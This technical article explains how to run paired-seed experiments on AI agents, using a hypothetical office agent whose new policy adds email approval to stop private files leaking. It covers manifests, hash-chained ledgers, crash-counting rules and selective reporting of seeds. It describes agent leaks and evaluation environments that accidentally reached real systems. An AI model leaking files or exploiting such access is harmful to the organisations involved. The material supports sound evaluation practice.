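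Corvelo Benz and colleagues express the benefit in their Proposition 1 as a reduction in variance equal to twice the covariance of the two scores. They state this for prompts drawn at random, but one step in the proof holds only for a fixed prompt. A simple case shows the problem. Suppose two models always answer the same half of the prompts correctly and always fail on the other half. Their scores never differ, with or without shared random numbers, so sharing can't reduce the variance. Yet the covariance over all prompts is 0.25, and the proposition would imply a reduction of 0.5. The correct reduction is

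$$2\,E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid x)\big]$$

which is twice the seed's part of the covariance, with $x$ now standing for the prompt. The shared prompt helps both designs equally. The correction doesn't affect the experiments, which measured the variance directly.

In one experiment, two Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions on computer science. Sharing random numbers between them gave the same precision with 40 per cent fewer samples. The saving reached 75 per cent for the most similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. Sharing requires no extra computation, but the models must use the same set of tokens, and the testers must control the sampler. The office experiment meets the first condition because both arms run the same model.

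Sharing can also change rankings that depend on how often one model beats another. Corvelo Benz and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical models and two prompts, each with one preferred answer:

| Model | Chance of preferred answer, prompt 1 | Chance of preferred answer, prompt 2 | Average win rate, separate noise | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
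| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first with separate noise, but model 1 ranks first with shared noise. With separate noise, a model can win by luck on a prompt where it is weaker. Shared noise turns these lucky wins into ties or losses. For any two models, wins minus losses is the same on average under both kinds of noise, so the ranking changes only because the win rate ignores losses.

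The team also found that sharing noise changed a ranking of real models. GPT-4o judged six versions of Llama on their answers to 500 questions. An 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place when the models used separate noise, but the original ranked first alone when they shared it.

An unsafe-action rate is an average, so sharing seeds doesn't change its expected value, but sharing does affect how many pairs disagree. The 24 and 8 in the office table depend on the seeds as well as the policies, and only their difference of 16 estimates the effect of v2. If the testers reported that v2 "prevented 24 leaks and caused eight", another team with separate seeds might find 28 and 12 and think the results conflict, even though the difference is still 16.

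### After the arms diverge

An agent makes thousands of random choices, and the two arms of an experiment may soon face different ones. The office experiment suits paired seeds because the model receives the same prompt under v1 and v2, and nothing it reads reveals the policy until it tries to email an outside address. If the testers run the model themselves with deterministic inference and a shared seed, the two runs are identical up to that point. If the agent never tries to email anyone outside, the runs are identical to the end and the difference between them is zero.

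Paired seeds lose this advantage when the system prompt changes, because the change alters the token scores from the first step. Even a small change will probably make two runs diverge quickly, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw early divergence when nothing had changed.

Once v2 holds an email for approval, the agent reads a different message than it would under v1, and the two runs may start using the same random numbers for different purposes. Suppose the office software takes every random number from one generator, and the next three numbers make a call succeed, fail and succeed. Under v1, the agent sends the email successfully, and then its folder search fails. Under v2, the call to the approver takes the first number, so sending the email fails and the search succeeds, even though both arms have the same seed.

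To prevent this, the testers can give each random event its own number instead of taking the next one from a common sequence. The software computes

$$u = h(\text{task},\ \text{seed},\ \text{component},\ \text{step})$$

where $h$ is a hash function whose output the software converts to a number between 0 and 1. The component might be the file search, the mail server or the model's sampler. If searches should fail 5 per cent of the time, a search fails when its $u$ is below 0.05. The approver has its own stream, so an extra call to it doesn't affect the search. Including the task also keeps one seed from giving all 400 tasks the same sequence of failures, which would make their results rise and fall together.

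The step should count only events of the same kind, such as searches of the contracts folder. If it counted all actions since the start of the run, the extra approval call would shift every later step by one, and the search would get a different number. Sakib uses keys that count events by kind, following a method by Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026). Each key contains the tool, the resource and how often that event has occurred, but no free text, so an agent can't escape a simulated outage by rewording its request.

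Paired agents can encounter different conditions even when their random numbers match. An agent that has just made several calls may hit a usage limit that the other avoids, and an agent that has changed a file will see different contents when it reads the file again. The software can start a new random stream for the model's sampler at each model call, keyed by the call's number. Both arms then start each reply with the same noise, even if an earlier reply was longer in one arm. But once the arms are working on different subproblems, the same noise is applied to different words and probably does little to make the outcomes alike.

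### How much correlation to expect

No published study appears to have measured how strongly shared seeds correlate the results of two policies in long agent runs. The closest measurement comes from Sakib, who trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools. A quarter of the tool calls were subject to faults, such as errors, outdated data or temporary limits, and about three quarters of the runs had at least one fault.

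Sakib ran each of 16 tasks eight times under each of eight fault schedules. Runs with the same schedule shared their faults but not their random word choices. The correlation between their results was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after it. Sharing the faults thus removed between a third and half of the variance in the difference between two runs of the same task. The effect also appeared during training, when all eight runs in a group received the same score in about 13 per cent of groups with separate faults and in more than half of those with shared faults.

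These correlations are probably higher than testers should expect. Both runs in Sakib's comparison used the same version of the model with the same rules, whereas an experiment compares two policies. No run could make more than 21 tool calls, so the runs had less time to diverge. Sakib also chose the faults so that luck would noticeably affect the results. In an office with a reliable mail server and no simulated failures, there would be no shared faults to raise the correlation.

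A shared seed can even make the two arms' results move in opposite directions. Suppose a slow search makes the v1 agent give up before it sends anything, but under v2 the slow search leaves the approver with an incomplete message, which the approver passes. The same fault then prevents a leak in one arm and causes one in the other. This is unlikely to dominate an experiment, but the testers can check by calculating the covariance from their results.

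They can also run v1 in both arms before they compare v1 with v2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples of the same model, so there is no true effect. With deterministic inference and the same seed, every office pair should agree, and any disagreement means that the seed doesn't control every source of variation. With a hosted model, some pairs will disagree, and the number that do shows how much noise remains after pairing.

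### Models without a seed

Many hosted models accept no seed or don't guarantee that it works. Testers can still pair runs by task and world, giving both arms the same files, inbox, clock and tool failures so that only the model's sampling differs. This pairing keeps all of the covariance due to the task and the part of the seed's contribution that comes from the environment. In Sakib's experiment, shared faults produced all of the correlation because the model's sampling was independent throughout.

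*ERRAND* (2026), a paper on the upkeep of agents' memory, describes experiments with paired seeds. Each run records a fingerprint of its software, its schedule of changes and its seed. The paper compares only runs with equal fingerprints, and both arms of each comparison run on the same machine. Sampling on the model's servers stays random, so a rerun reproduces the world and the distribution of results but not the result of each run. The paper therefore bases its claims on differences between arms for each seed, never on single runs.

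The office testers should also run the two members of a pair close together in time and vary which one goes first. If they ran all of v1 on Monday and all of v2 on Thursday, an update to the hosted model on Wednesday would look like an effect of the policy, even with runs paired by seed.

Even where a provider supports fixed seeds, they do not replace repeated runs. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it removes prediction noise only for exactly the same model. Averaging several runs per task reduces the noise with any model or provider.

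### How many runs are enough?

To plan an experiment, the testers choose the smallest difference they want to detect, $\delta$, and estimate how much results vary. Bjarnason and colleagues derive a formula for unpaired comparisons. They treat one pass through all 500 tasks of their coding benchmark as a single measurement. If the scores of repeated passes have the standard deviation $\sigma$ and each arm gets $n$ passes, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The difference has to be large enough to clear the threshold for significance with some margin for bad luck:

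$$\delta \ge (z_1+z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{2\sigma^2(z_1+z_2)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5 per cent significance level, $z_1$ is 1.96. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_2$ is 0.84. The median standard deviation in the repeated coding runs was 1.5 points. To detect a difference of 2 points, the formula gives 8.8, so each arm needs nine passes, or 4,500 runs. Detecting a 1-point difference requires 36 passes per arm, roughly four times as many. Raising the chance of detecting the 2-point difference to 95 per cent requires 15 passes per arm.

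Shared seeds reduce the number of passes needed if they make the two arms' scores positively correlated. With a correlation of $r$ between paired passes, the number needed is multiplied by $1-r$. If $r$ were 0.35, near the lower end of Sakib's range, six passes would be enough instead of nine. With so few passes, the formula slightly underestimates the number needed, because the testers also have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same data.

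More passes give a more precise answer for the same 500 tasks, but they can't show whether the answer would hold for others. If the testers care only about the tasks they have, this doesn't matter. But the office tasks stand for requests that the agent will meet later, so the testers also need enough tasks. For one pair per task, the corresponding formula is

$$N \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A-B)\,(z_1+z_2)^2}{\delta^2}$$

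To detect a difference of 4 points with the office variance of 0.0784, the testers need 385 tasks, so their 400 were just enough. Without pairing, they would have needed 880 in each arm. To detect a difference of 2 points with about the same share of disagreeing pairs, they would need more than 1,500 tasks. They don't know this share before the experiment, but they can estimate it from a pilot with tasks that they won't use again.

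### Choosing seeds after seeing the results

Pairing protects against luck that affects one arm more than the other, but it doesn't stop testers from reporting only the seeds they like. Suppose the two policies are equally safe, and the measured difference between them varies by chance from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the testers try ten seeds and publish only the one most favourable to v2, it will on average show an improvement of about 3 points. Anyone could still reproduce every number in the published table by using the same seed.

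Sakib's experiment shows how much can depend on a single seed. He compared how well models learned with shared faults and with separate ones. He had announced beforehand that shared faults would count as better only if their advantage averaged at least 0.03 over three seeds and was positive for every seed. The advantages were 0.054, −0.002 and 0.059. They averaged 0.037, but the second was negative, so the result failed the test. Without that seed, the average would have been 0.057 and both conditions would have been met.

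*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in Minecraft benefit from earlier experience. The team compared relevant, irrelevant and shuffled experience with none at all, under matched conditions and with five seeds. Relevant experience seemed to help slightly in one group of tasks, but all the confidence intervals included zero, and the team concluded that there was no stable benefit. The paper reports all five seeds, so readers can see that the gain depended on just one of them.

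Testers can avoid choosing seeds by their results if they list the seeds before the first run and report the results for every one. Any seeds will do, such as 1 to 5, except those used while developing v2, because the testers may have adjusted the policy to the chance events those seeds produce.

Researchers also need a rule for adding seeds. If they add one at a time and stop as soon as the result is significant, they will find false effects far more often than the stated 5 per cent. *ERRAND* followed a plan fixed in advance, with five seeds for its main tests and eight for one important comparison. The plan allowed up to eleven seeds if that comparison needed more precision.

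### Pairs with a failed member

If one run in a pair crashes or times out, the simplest solution is to drop both runs, which keeps the arms balanced. This is fair if the failure had nothing to do with the policy or the agent's behaviour, for example if a power cut stopped the computer.

Many failures aren't like that. Under v2, the agent has to wait for an approver whenever it emails an outside address, so v2 runs are more likely to time out on the tasks where a leak was possible. Suppose that in eight of the 24 pairs that were unsafe only under v1, the v2 run had in fact timed out, and a script had counted it as safe. The result depends on what the testers do with these eight pairs:

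| Treatment of the eight v2 timeouts | Pairs unsafe only under v1 | Pairs unsafe only under v2 | Difference in points | Exact McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 24 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.007 |
| Drop the pairs | 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Count as unsafe | 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.15 |

Two per cent of the v2 runs are enough to halve the improvement and make it statistically unclear. In the first row, v2 gets credit for runs that stopped early, while in the third, every interrupted run counts as a leak. The timeouts matter only if the two rows lead to different conclusions about the policy, in which case the testers should publish both and find out why the runs stopped.

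Researchers may repeat failed runs if they set the conditions for doing so beforehand. A sensible rule is to repeat the whole pair, with the same seed, when the cause lies outside the experiment, and to apply this rule without looking at the completed run's result. If they repeat only the v2 run, a hosted model may have changed since the other run in the pair. If the agent itself caused the timeout, for instance by repeatedly asking for approval, the timeout is part of how it behaves under v2, and repeating the run would hide it.

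## What belongs in an experiment manifest?

Rules about seeds, extra runs and repeats protect a result only if the testers set them before the first run and then follow them. A manifest lets other people check both. It consists of a plan and a run record. Before the first run, the testers freeze the plan, which lists the runs and settings they intend to use. The software writes the run record during the experiment to show what actually happened.

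The plan for the office experiment lists 800 runs, 400 under each policy. Suppose the record contains 791 completed runs and nine that stopped early, seven of them under v2. A reader with both documents can see that nine results are missing, mostly from one arm, but might not discover this from the 791 completed traces alone.

The plan and the record can also differ in their settings. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) tested whether outdated instructions mislead a small language model on shopping problems. The manifests for eight of the 32 main runs lacked a required seed. The program read the seed, 0, from a separate run-order file and added it to a copy of the manifest in memory, so the manifests on disk still lacked it. The saved requests show that the model received seed 0 in all eight runs, but not whether Cao had chosen it beforehand.

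A list of runs compiled afterwards can't replace the plan. While writing the paper, Cao made an index of all the main runs, with their settings and hashes, and states that it is not a "prospective experiment manifest". The index helps readers find the files but can't prove which runs Cao had intended. Records are also missing from an earlier part of the project, in which Cao adapted a program to six versions of a web shop. Cao reports no change to the agent's stored instructions during this work, but nobody saved a hash of the instructions at each version. Readers could have used those hashes to check the claim, but now have to rely on a retrospective account.

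### A plan for the office experiment

The plan might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters:

```json
{
  "experiment": "office-approval-1",
  "code": {"commit": "9c1f", "uncommitted_changes": "none"},
  "dependencies": "52be",
  "container_image": "d07a",
  "model": {
    "provider": "Example AI",
    "id": "example-model-2026-08-01",
    "temperature": 1.0,
    "max_output_tokens": 4096,
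    "request_dates": ["2026-10-12", "2026-10-14"]
  },
  "system_prompt": "1b66",
  "tools": "e3d8",
  "tasks": {"file": "40fa", "count": 400},
  "starting_state": "8b25",
  "seeds": {"office": 1, "run_order": 7, "model": "not supported"},
  "budget": {"model_calls": 60, "minutes": 20, "retries_per_call": 2},
  "grader": "c91e",
  "reporting_rule": "5fd3",
  "run_order": "b6a0",
  "arms": {
    "v1": {"policy_file": "a41c", "effective_policy": "03bd"},
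    "v2": {"policy_file": "7e90", "effective_policy": "f118"}
  },
  "allowed_difference": "email_outside"
}
```

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) also lists most of these fields for experiments in which a language model controls a robot arm through tools. In its main experiment, the agent attempted 40 simulated tasks with ten seeds each and succeeded in 56 of the 400 runs.

A commit is a saved version of the code, which the version-control program Git identifies by a hash. It doesn't include edits that a tester hasn't committed, so Chen and colleagues also require a hash of those changes. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records only a yes-or-no flag, which shows that the commit is incomplete but not what is missing. A hash lets readers check a copy of the changes but not recreate them, so testers have to save the changes as well. It is simpler to prevent the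 program from starting until everybody has committed their edits. The dependencies field holds the hash of a file that lists the exact version of every software library, and the container image holds the installed libraries themselves.

The model fields need dates because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it. The list by Chen and colleagues includes the period of the requests, to be recorded whenever possible. Yet their published settings for the 400 runs give the model only as "gpt-5.6-luna" and include no request dates. The batch name contains 20260730, which is probably the best clue to when the runs took place. Both this experiment and the one in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sent their requests to the models through an intermediary. In such cases, a plan should name both the intermediary and the company that runs the model, because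 either can change a setting.

The policy hashes cover the rules in force, including the simulated approver's prompt. The tools field covers the descriptions the model reads, the arguments it may pass and the code that carries out the calls. Some tools are also models. The robot agent used seven of these for tasks such as outlining objects and proposing grasps, and Chen and colleagues list a separate hash for each. If the office agent's file search uses a model to rank documents, a new version of that model could put the private contract at the top of the results.

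The plan identifies the tasks and the starting state by their hashes. Each seed needs a name that shows what it controls. Cao used one kind of seed for the model and another only to arrange the runs, so a field called "seed" could have meant either. In the office plan, the office seed controls the tool failures and the run-order seed shuffles the tasks. The provider doesn't accept a seed for the model, and the plan records this so that nobody mistakes the missing seed for an oversight.

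Budgets can affect results as much as prompts do. The robot agent had 30 minutes for most tasks and an hour for the longest ones, along with limits on model turns, tool calls and tokens. Of its 344 unsuccessful runs, 215 ended because time ran out, so a longer limit might have raised the success rate. In a safety test, a short limit can make the agent look safer than it is. The number of retries also matters because it determines how many times the harness calls a failing provider before stopping.

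If the grader is a language model, its hash must cover the prompt and settings, and the plan should name the model. The plan should also include the reporting rule, so that the testers decide how to count crashed runs before they know which arm has more of them. The last field names the only setting that may differ between the arms.

Testers can publish most of a manifest, but not passwords or the addresses of private servers. Chen and colleagues remove these from the public version. They print the first 12 characters of each hash and provide the full hashes in a data file. Replacing a secret with its hash does not always hide it, because anyone who suspects that a hash represents a particular customer's email address can hash that address and compare the two.

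### From plan to run record

Shao and colleagues describe a working version of this procedure. They wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed a security task in a simulated network, where the agent had to find a value, carry out eight intermediate actions and then use the value again. The model often tried to log in to one service when it should have been looking for information on others. The team suspected that it had confused the protocols, the rules programs use to communicate with each service. They generated 92 versions of the network and planned three runs on each: one with a hint about the protocols, one with an equally long but uninformative message, and one with no message.

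Their manifest lists all 276 runs with the task, seed, model, provider settings, limits, message type and when the agent receives the message. A program checks that every set of three is complete and that the messages have the expected hashes. After a review, the team records the final manifest and the code version in a separate approval file. The program that starts the runs compares the current files with the approval file and stops if they don't match. This check detects an edited message or a changed agent setting, but not a change to a hosted model, which the team can't hash.

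The manifest also fixes the order of the runs beforehand. The program always takes the next uncompleted position, so no one can choose runs based on the results so far. A tester who has seen v2 do well on the first 100 office tasks can't postpone the tasks that look risky, and stopping early would leave a visible gap.

The run record is a ledger. The software can add entries to it but never changes existing ones. Shao and colleagues add an entry each time they prepare, start, finish, lose or evaluate a run. After an interruption, the program reads the ledger and continues from the right position. If a run fails because of a software fault, its entry stays in the ledger and no later run replaces it.

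Seven of the 276 runs failed this way, all from the same error. Five were in the uninformative-message group, two were in the no-message group and none were in the hint group. The plan required each run to reach the point where the message arrived, but it didn't say what to do with runs that a software fault cut short. Shao and colleagues decided to exclude them before looking at the outcomes and reported this as a later clarification of the plan. They put the rule into the plan for their next experiment. The ledger let readers see how many runs this gap in the plan affected and in which groups.

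For the office experiment, the ledger might begin with these entries:

```json
{"entry": 1, "run": "task-217/v2", "event": "started",
 "plan": "6ab0", "previous": "none"}
{"entry": 2, "run": "task-217/v2", "event": "timed out",
 "plan": "6ab0", "previous": "d4f1"}
{"entry": 3, "run": "task-217/v1", "event": "started",
 "plan": "6ab0", "previous": "80c7"}
```

The plan field holds the hash of the whole plan, and "previous" holds the hash of the entry before. If $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$, without the previous hash, and $H$ is the hash function, the hash of the entry is

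$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

If someone changes "timed out" to "finished" in entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the hash recorded in entry 3. A person who controls the file could recalculate every later hash, so the testers should send the latest hash to someone outside the team each day. Removing the last few entries leaves the chain intact, but comparing the file with the plan shows that runs are missing.

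The traces need a similar link to the plan. Hu and colleagues built a system that connects each claim in an agent's answer to the passage it cites and the trace of the run that produced it. To test it, they swapped parts between individually valid records, for example by attaching one claim's citation and trace to a different claim. When the citation and trace were separate records, checks caught 18 per cent of the swapped claims. Giving both records the same run number raised this to 23 per cent. When a single hash covered the claim, evidence, trace and manifest together, the checks caught 99 per cent. Across all types of swap, they caught 1,275 of 1,280.

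In the office experiment, someone could put a v1 trace in the v2 folder by mistake. The trace would be intact, and a script might trust the name of the folder. The harness can prevent this by calculating one hash for each run from all the parts that belong together:

$$h_{\text{run}} = H(\text{plan},\ \text{run name},\ \text{effective policy},\ \text{trace})$$

If the script is meant to load a v2 run but loads a v1 trace, the hash doesn't match. These checks are fast. In Hu and colleagues' system, writing the record, verifying it and checking the saved copy together took about 2 milliseconds per run.

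Hu and colleagues create a new manifest and repeat the final test if they change the prompt, tool definitions, model version or selection of tasks. If the office testers find an ambiguous sentence in the approver's prompt after 300 runs, they can finish under the old plan or start again under a new one. They shouldn't combine runs from both plans, because "v2" would then refer to two different policies. The 300 runs stay in the ledger either way.

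Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment with a newer model and kept the plan unchanged. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hint had increased the share of runs that found the value from 66 to 95 per cent. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it reduced the share from 99 to 79 per cent. Because the networks, messages, order and limits were the same, the reversal can't have come from a rewritten hint. However, the same settings may not suit both models equally well. For instance, each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, and a model that writes more before acting would reach that limit more often. The experiment doesn't show why the newer model reacted differently.

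### Checking that the arms differ in one setting

A program can compare the arms field by field. Let $m_1(f)$ be the value of field $f$ in a v1 run and $m_2(f)$ its value in the matching v2 run. The program finds the set of fields that differ:

$$D = \{f : m_1(f) \ne m_2(f)\}$$

It accepts the pair only if $D$ contains just the approval rule for outside email. If $D$ contains another field, something other than the rule might explain the result. If $D$ is empty, the v2 policy never loaded and the testers compared v1 with itself. Chen and colleagues treat a run as invalid in either case. They also exclude a pair if a fault may have affected one of its runs.

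The program has to compare the settings in the effective policies rather than their hashes, which will differ in any case. It also has to ignore fields that always differ between runs, such as the run's name, the time and the trace. The testers should publish the list of ignored fields, because adding the model's name to it could hide a serious error.

The program should compare the arms in the plan before the experiment starts and in the run record after it ends. Suppose the office harness switches to a smaller model whenever the main one is busy, and this happens in 12 v2 runs. The plan names one model for both arms, so the first comparison finds nothing wrong. The second comparison finds the 12 affected pairs if the harness saved the model name from each response rather than copying it from the plan.

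The earlier robot experiments by Chen and colleagues show why manifests need these fields. They tested whether notes from past attempts would help the agent. In one comparison, the agent succeeded in four of 30 runs without the notes and one of 30 with them. The manifests recorded the task, seed, budget, result and whether the notes were available. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the manifests "do not uniformly freeze" the identity of the planner (the model that controls the robot) or the hashes of its system prompt and written skills.

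They describe the notes as the only difference between the arms, but readers can't confirm from the manifests that the model and prompt were the same. Chen and colleagues point out that the missing fields don't change the recorded results but make them harder to attribute to a model or to reproduce. The counts of four and one still describe those 60 runs, but if another team got different counts, nobody could tell whether it had failed to reproduce the result or had used a different model.

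### What existing tools provide

Testers don't have to build all of this themselves. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, writes a log for each evaluation with the task, the model and its settings, the code commit, package versions, scores, and a transcript of each attempt. This covers much of the run record. The office testers would still need a comparison of the two arms and a frozen list of all 800 runs, so that they could notice an evaluation that never started.

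Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases come from machine learning, where researchers may train hundreds of versions of a model. They collect settings, results and files in a searchable database, and can also save the version of the code. They suit the office experiment if the harness sends them the right fields, but they won't record the approver's prompt unless somebody includes it.

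Provenance standards define how to record where a file came from. W3C PROV, from the organisation that sets web standards, represents this history with entities, activities and agents, as Hu and colleagues note. In the office experiment, the policy file and trace would be entities and the run would be an activity. The testers would be agents, because PROV uses the word for anyone or anything responsible for an activity. A PROV record can show that a run used the v2 policy and generated a particular trace, and can link the run to a plan. But PROV is a general vocabulary, so it doesn't require a prompt hash or a token limit.

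RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files with a machine-readable description of them. The testers could use it to publish the plan, ledger, traces and scripts in one folder that other software can read. Hu and colleagues cite in-toto, a software security framework that ties the steps of producing software to a signed description of the process. For stronger evidence of who did what, the testers could use a similar signature to show that the reviewer approved the office plan, though it wouldn't show that the plan is good.

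### Finding old runs with a faulty setting

In 2026, some test environments turned out to have access to real systems. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents. Any such review depends on the runs' records. Reviewers can use the manifests to identify runs that had access they shouldn't have had, then read the traces to see what the agents did with it.

Suppose the office testers discover that an incorrect network setting connected their simulated mail server to the real internet for two weeks. If every run record contains a hash of the run's network settings, they can search for the hash of the faulty settings to find every affected run, then check those traces for messages to real addresses. If they saved only the experiment's name, they have to guess from the dates or search every trace. A search that finds no incident is also more convincing when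 the testers can show that it covered all the exposed runs.

Companies that pay contractors to test their agents could ask for this search in the contract. Once someone identifies a faulty configuration, the contractor would have to tell each customer which of that customer's past runs used it, on which dates and with which models. The contractor could do this without showing one customer's traces to another. It would have to keep the manifests long enough to search them later, and the traces too if the customer wants to know what happened in those runs.

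The answer would still be incomplete if the manifest contained only the intended network settings. The harness should therefore repeat one conformance test at the start of each run. It should try to reach a forbidden but harmless address and save the result. Customers could then also ask for every run in which this attempt succeeded.

### What the author leaves out

A manifest can omit settings that its author didn't think to include or chose not to disclose. In the robot experiment, for example, three of the 400 runs lack complete results because their simulator sessions expired after about 30 minutes, although the agent had an hour for these tasks. The published settings include the hour but not the session lifetime. Chen and colleagues could identify the problem because the run record contained an error. A missing setting that causes no error, such as a provider's undisclosed limit on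 reply length, is much harder to notice.

An agreed list of required fields helps with settings that people know about. If the list includes the planner's identity, a team that didn't save it has to write "not recorded", as Chen and colleagues in effect do for their earlier experiments. Readers then know what they can't check, without having to notice for themselves that a field is missing.

Software can also collect information without anyone deciding whether it is important, by saving every request to the model, listing all installed packages and hashing entire folders. Cao hashed 3,405 files before the last eight runs and found all of them present and unchanged afterwards. But in those runs the program inserted the missing seed in memory. The change was harmless and Cao disclosed it, but checking the files could not have revealed it. It did show up in the saved requests, which is a good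 reason to record what the harness sends as well as the files it reads.

None of this stops someone from falsifying the record. Hu and colleagues assume that the software running the agent and recording its observations is trustworthy. Their system calculates the hash after the agent has answered, so it can reveal later changes but not an entry that was false from the start. An intact record can also contain a bad argument. In one test, the team used a simple check for support based on shared words. The system rejected all 144 records with altered structure but accepted all 16 in which a claim shared enough words with its source to pass that check. Stronger protection against false entries would need evidence from outside the recorder, such as signed logs or hardware that can confirm which software is running.

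The office testers can get outside evidence more easily, from the provider's bill. If the ledger lists 30,000 model calls over three days and the provider charged for 45,000, the testers have to account for the other 15,000. They may have used those calls to debug the harness, or to rerun the experiment and keep the better result.

That second possibility is a problem even if every manifest is accurate, because a team can pick the best of ten frozen plans just as it can pick the best of ten seeds. Customers could make this harder by accepting results only from plans whose hashes the team sent to them or to an independent registry before the first run. They would then know there were ten plans and could ask for the results of the other nine.

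## How are result tables rebuilt from raw traces?

Even if the office testers registered a single plan and kept accurate manifests, their published rates could be wrong, because they could make mistakes when turning 800 traces into two percentages. A script should do the whole calculation, so that anyone with the traces can repeat it and see every decision in it.

### From traces to a table

The script starts with the traces exactly as the harness saved them. If a trace needs correcting, the testers put a corrected copy beside it and leave the original unchanged.

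A grader then checks each run for whether a private file left the company. For the office agent, the grader can be ordinary code that searches the outgoing mail for the contents of the private files. Searching for file names would be easier but would miss renamed copies. The script saves the grader's hash with every verdict so that readers can distinguish a repaired grader's verdicts from older ones.

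Next, the script writes one row for every run in the plan:

```csv
run,policy,status,leak,grader,trace
task-001/v1,v1,finished,no,c91e,7b02
task-001/v2,v2,finished,no,c91e,e4d6
task-002/v1,v1,finished,yes,c91e,19fa
task-002/v2,v2,crashed,unknown,c91e,a83c
task-003/v1,v1,not started,unknown,c91e,none
```

The script takes the list of runs from the plan, so runs with no trace still get a row. For example, task 3 never started under v1, so a script that read only the trace folder would leave that run out and calculate the v1 rate from 399 runs.

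The grader checks crashed runs too, because an agent that leaks a file and then crashes has still leaked it. "Unknown" means the run didn't finish and no private file had leaked before it stopped.

Finally, the script applies the reporting rule. This Python function calculates the rate under three different rules:

```python
def rates(rows, policy):
    runs = [r for r in rows if r["policy"] == policy]
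    assert len(runs) == 400
    unsafe = sum(r["leak"] == "yes" for r in runs)
    unknown = sum(r["leak"] == "unknown" for r in runs)
    return {
        "unknown": unknown,
        "unknown counted as safe": unsafe / len(runs),
        "known outcomes only": unsafe / (len(runs) - unknown),
        "unknown counted as unsafe": (unsafe + unknown) / len(runs),
    }
```

The third line stops the program if a row is missing. The script also inserts the results into the article's table and any sentence that mentions them. An author who types "8 per cent" into the abstract by hand may forget to update it when a repaired grader finds two more leaks.

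Testers can check that the results can be rebuilt by deleting every file except the traces, the plan and the code, then rebuilding the article on a different computer. If a language model did the grading, they have to keep its verdicts too. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) provides a script that regenerates each of its tables from saved verdicts.

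### Sixty crashed runs

On the harder set of 400 tasks, the office agent leaked a file in 48 runs under v1 and 32 under v2, or 12 and 8 per cent. Suppose that 10 of the v1 runs and 50 of the v2 runs had crashed, and the testers had counted them all as safe. The function gives these results:

| Reporting rule | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count crashed runs as safe | 48 of 400 = 12.0% | 32 of 400 = 8.0% |
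| Use finished runs only | 48 of 390 = 12.3% | 32 of 350 = 9.1% |
| Count crashed runs as unsafe | 58 of 400 = 14.5% | 82 of 400 = 20.5% |

Policy v2 looks safer under the first two rules and more dangerous under the third.

Counting crashes as safe shows how many planned runs led to a leak. A company needs this number if it expects the same crashes in daily use and wants to know how many files it will lose. But if the crashes came from faulty test computers, the deployed agent will finish those tasks, and some of them may end in a leak. A policy can also score well under this rule by breaking the agent, since an agent that always crashes immediately gets a perfect score.

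The rate among finished runs shows how often the agent leaks when it finishes a task. It is a fair estimate for all tasks only if the crashed runs would have leaked about as often as the finished ones. As with the timeouts, this is doubtful for v2 if the agent tends to crash while waiting for the approver.

Counting every crash as unsafe gives an upper limit on the number of unsafe runs for each policy. A company may want this number if it must avoid underestimating the risk, even though the 50 crashed v2 runs probably wouldn't all have ended in a leak.

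The possible range for the difference between the policies is even wider than the table suggests. If all of the crashed v2 runs would have leaked and none of the crashed v1 runs would have, v2 is 8.5 points worse than v1. In the opposite case, v2 is 6.5 points better. The testers can narrow this range only by making assumptions about the crashed runs.

One way to test the improvement is to work out how many hidden leaks would cancel it. If the crashed v1 runs had leaked at the same rate as the finished ones, v1 would have about 49 leaks in total. v2 would reach that number if about 17 of its 50 crashed runs had leaked. That is 34 per cent, nearly four times the rate in its finished runs. The v1 runs on the same 50 tasks help show whether this is plausible. Seventeen leaks under v2 would be surprising if the agent leaked in four of those v1 runs, but not if it leaked in 20.

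Whichever rule the testers choose, they should print the number of crashes next to the rate. One in eight v2 runs crashed, and a company might reject the policy for that reason alone.

### How popular software counts failures

Readers can't do this calculation for most published agent results. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories that compute benchmark scores or training metrics, including agent harnesses, evaluation libraries and reinforcement learning frameworks. They pinned one version of each in April 2026 and read the code that handles crashes, timeouts and unreadable replies. None of the 50 reported the number of failed or skipped runs alongside the score.

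The audit has 51 entries because two parts of one repository handle failures differently. In 11 entries, serious failures changed the headline score without notice. In another 31, the software dropped failures without a visible count. In the other nine, it logged failures, but not next to the score.

For example, the code of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, averaged only the tasks that had produced a score. SWE-agent, a coding agent, could delete a task from its list of submissions if the run went over its cost limit. FastChat, whose MT-Bench test uses a language model as a judge, gave an answer a score of −1 if it couldn't read the judge's verdict, then left that answer out of the average. If the verdicts on one model were unreadable more often than those on another, the two models could swap ranks without any sign of it in the published scores.

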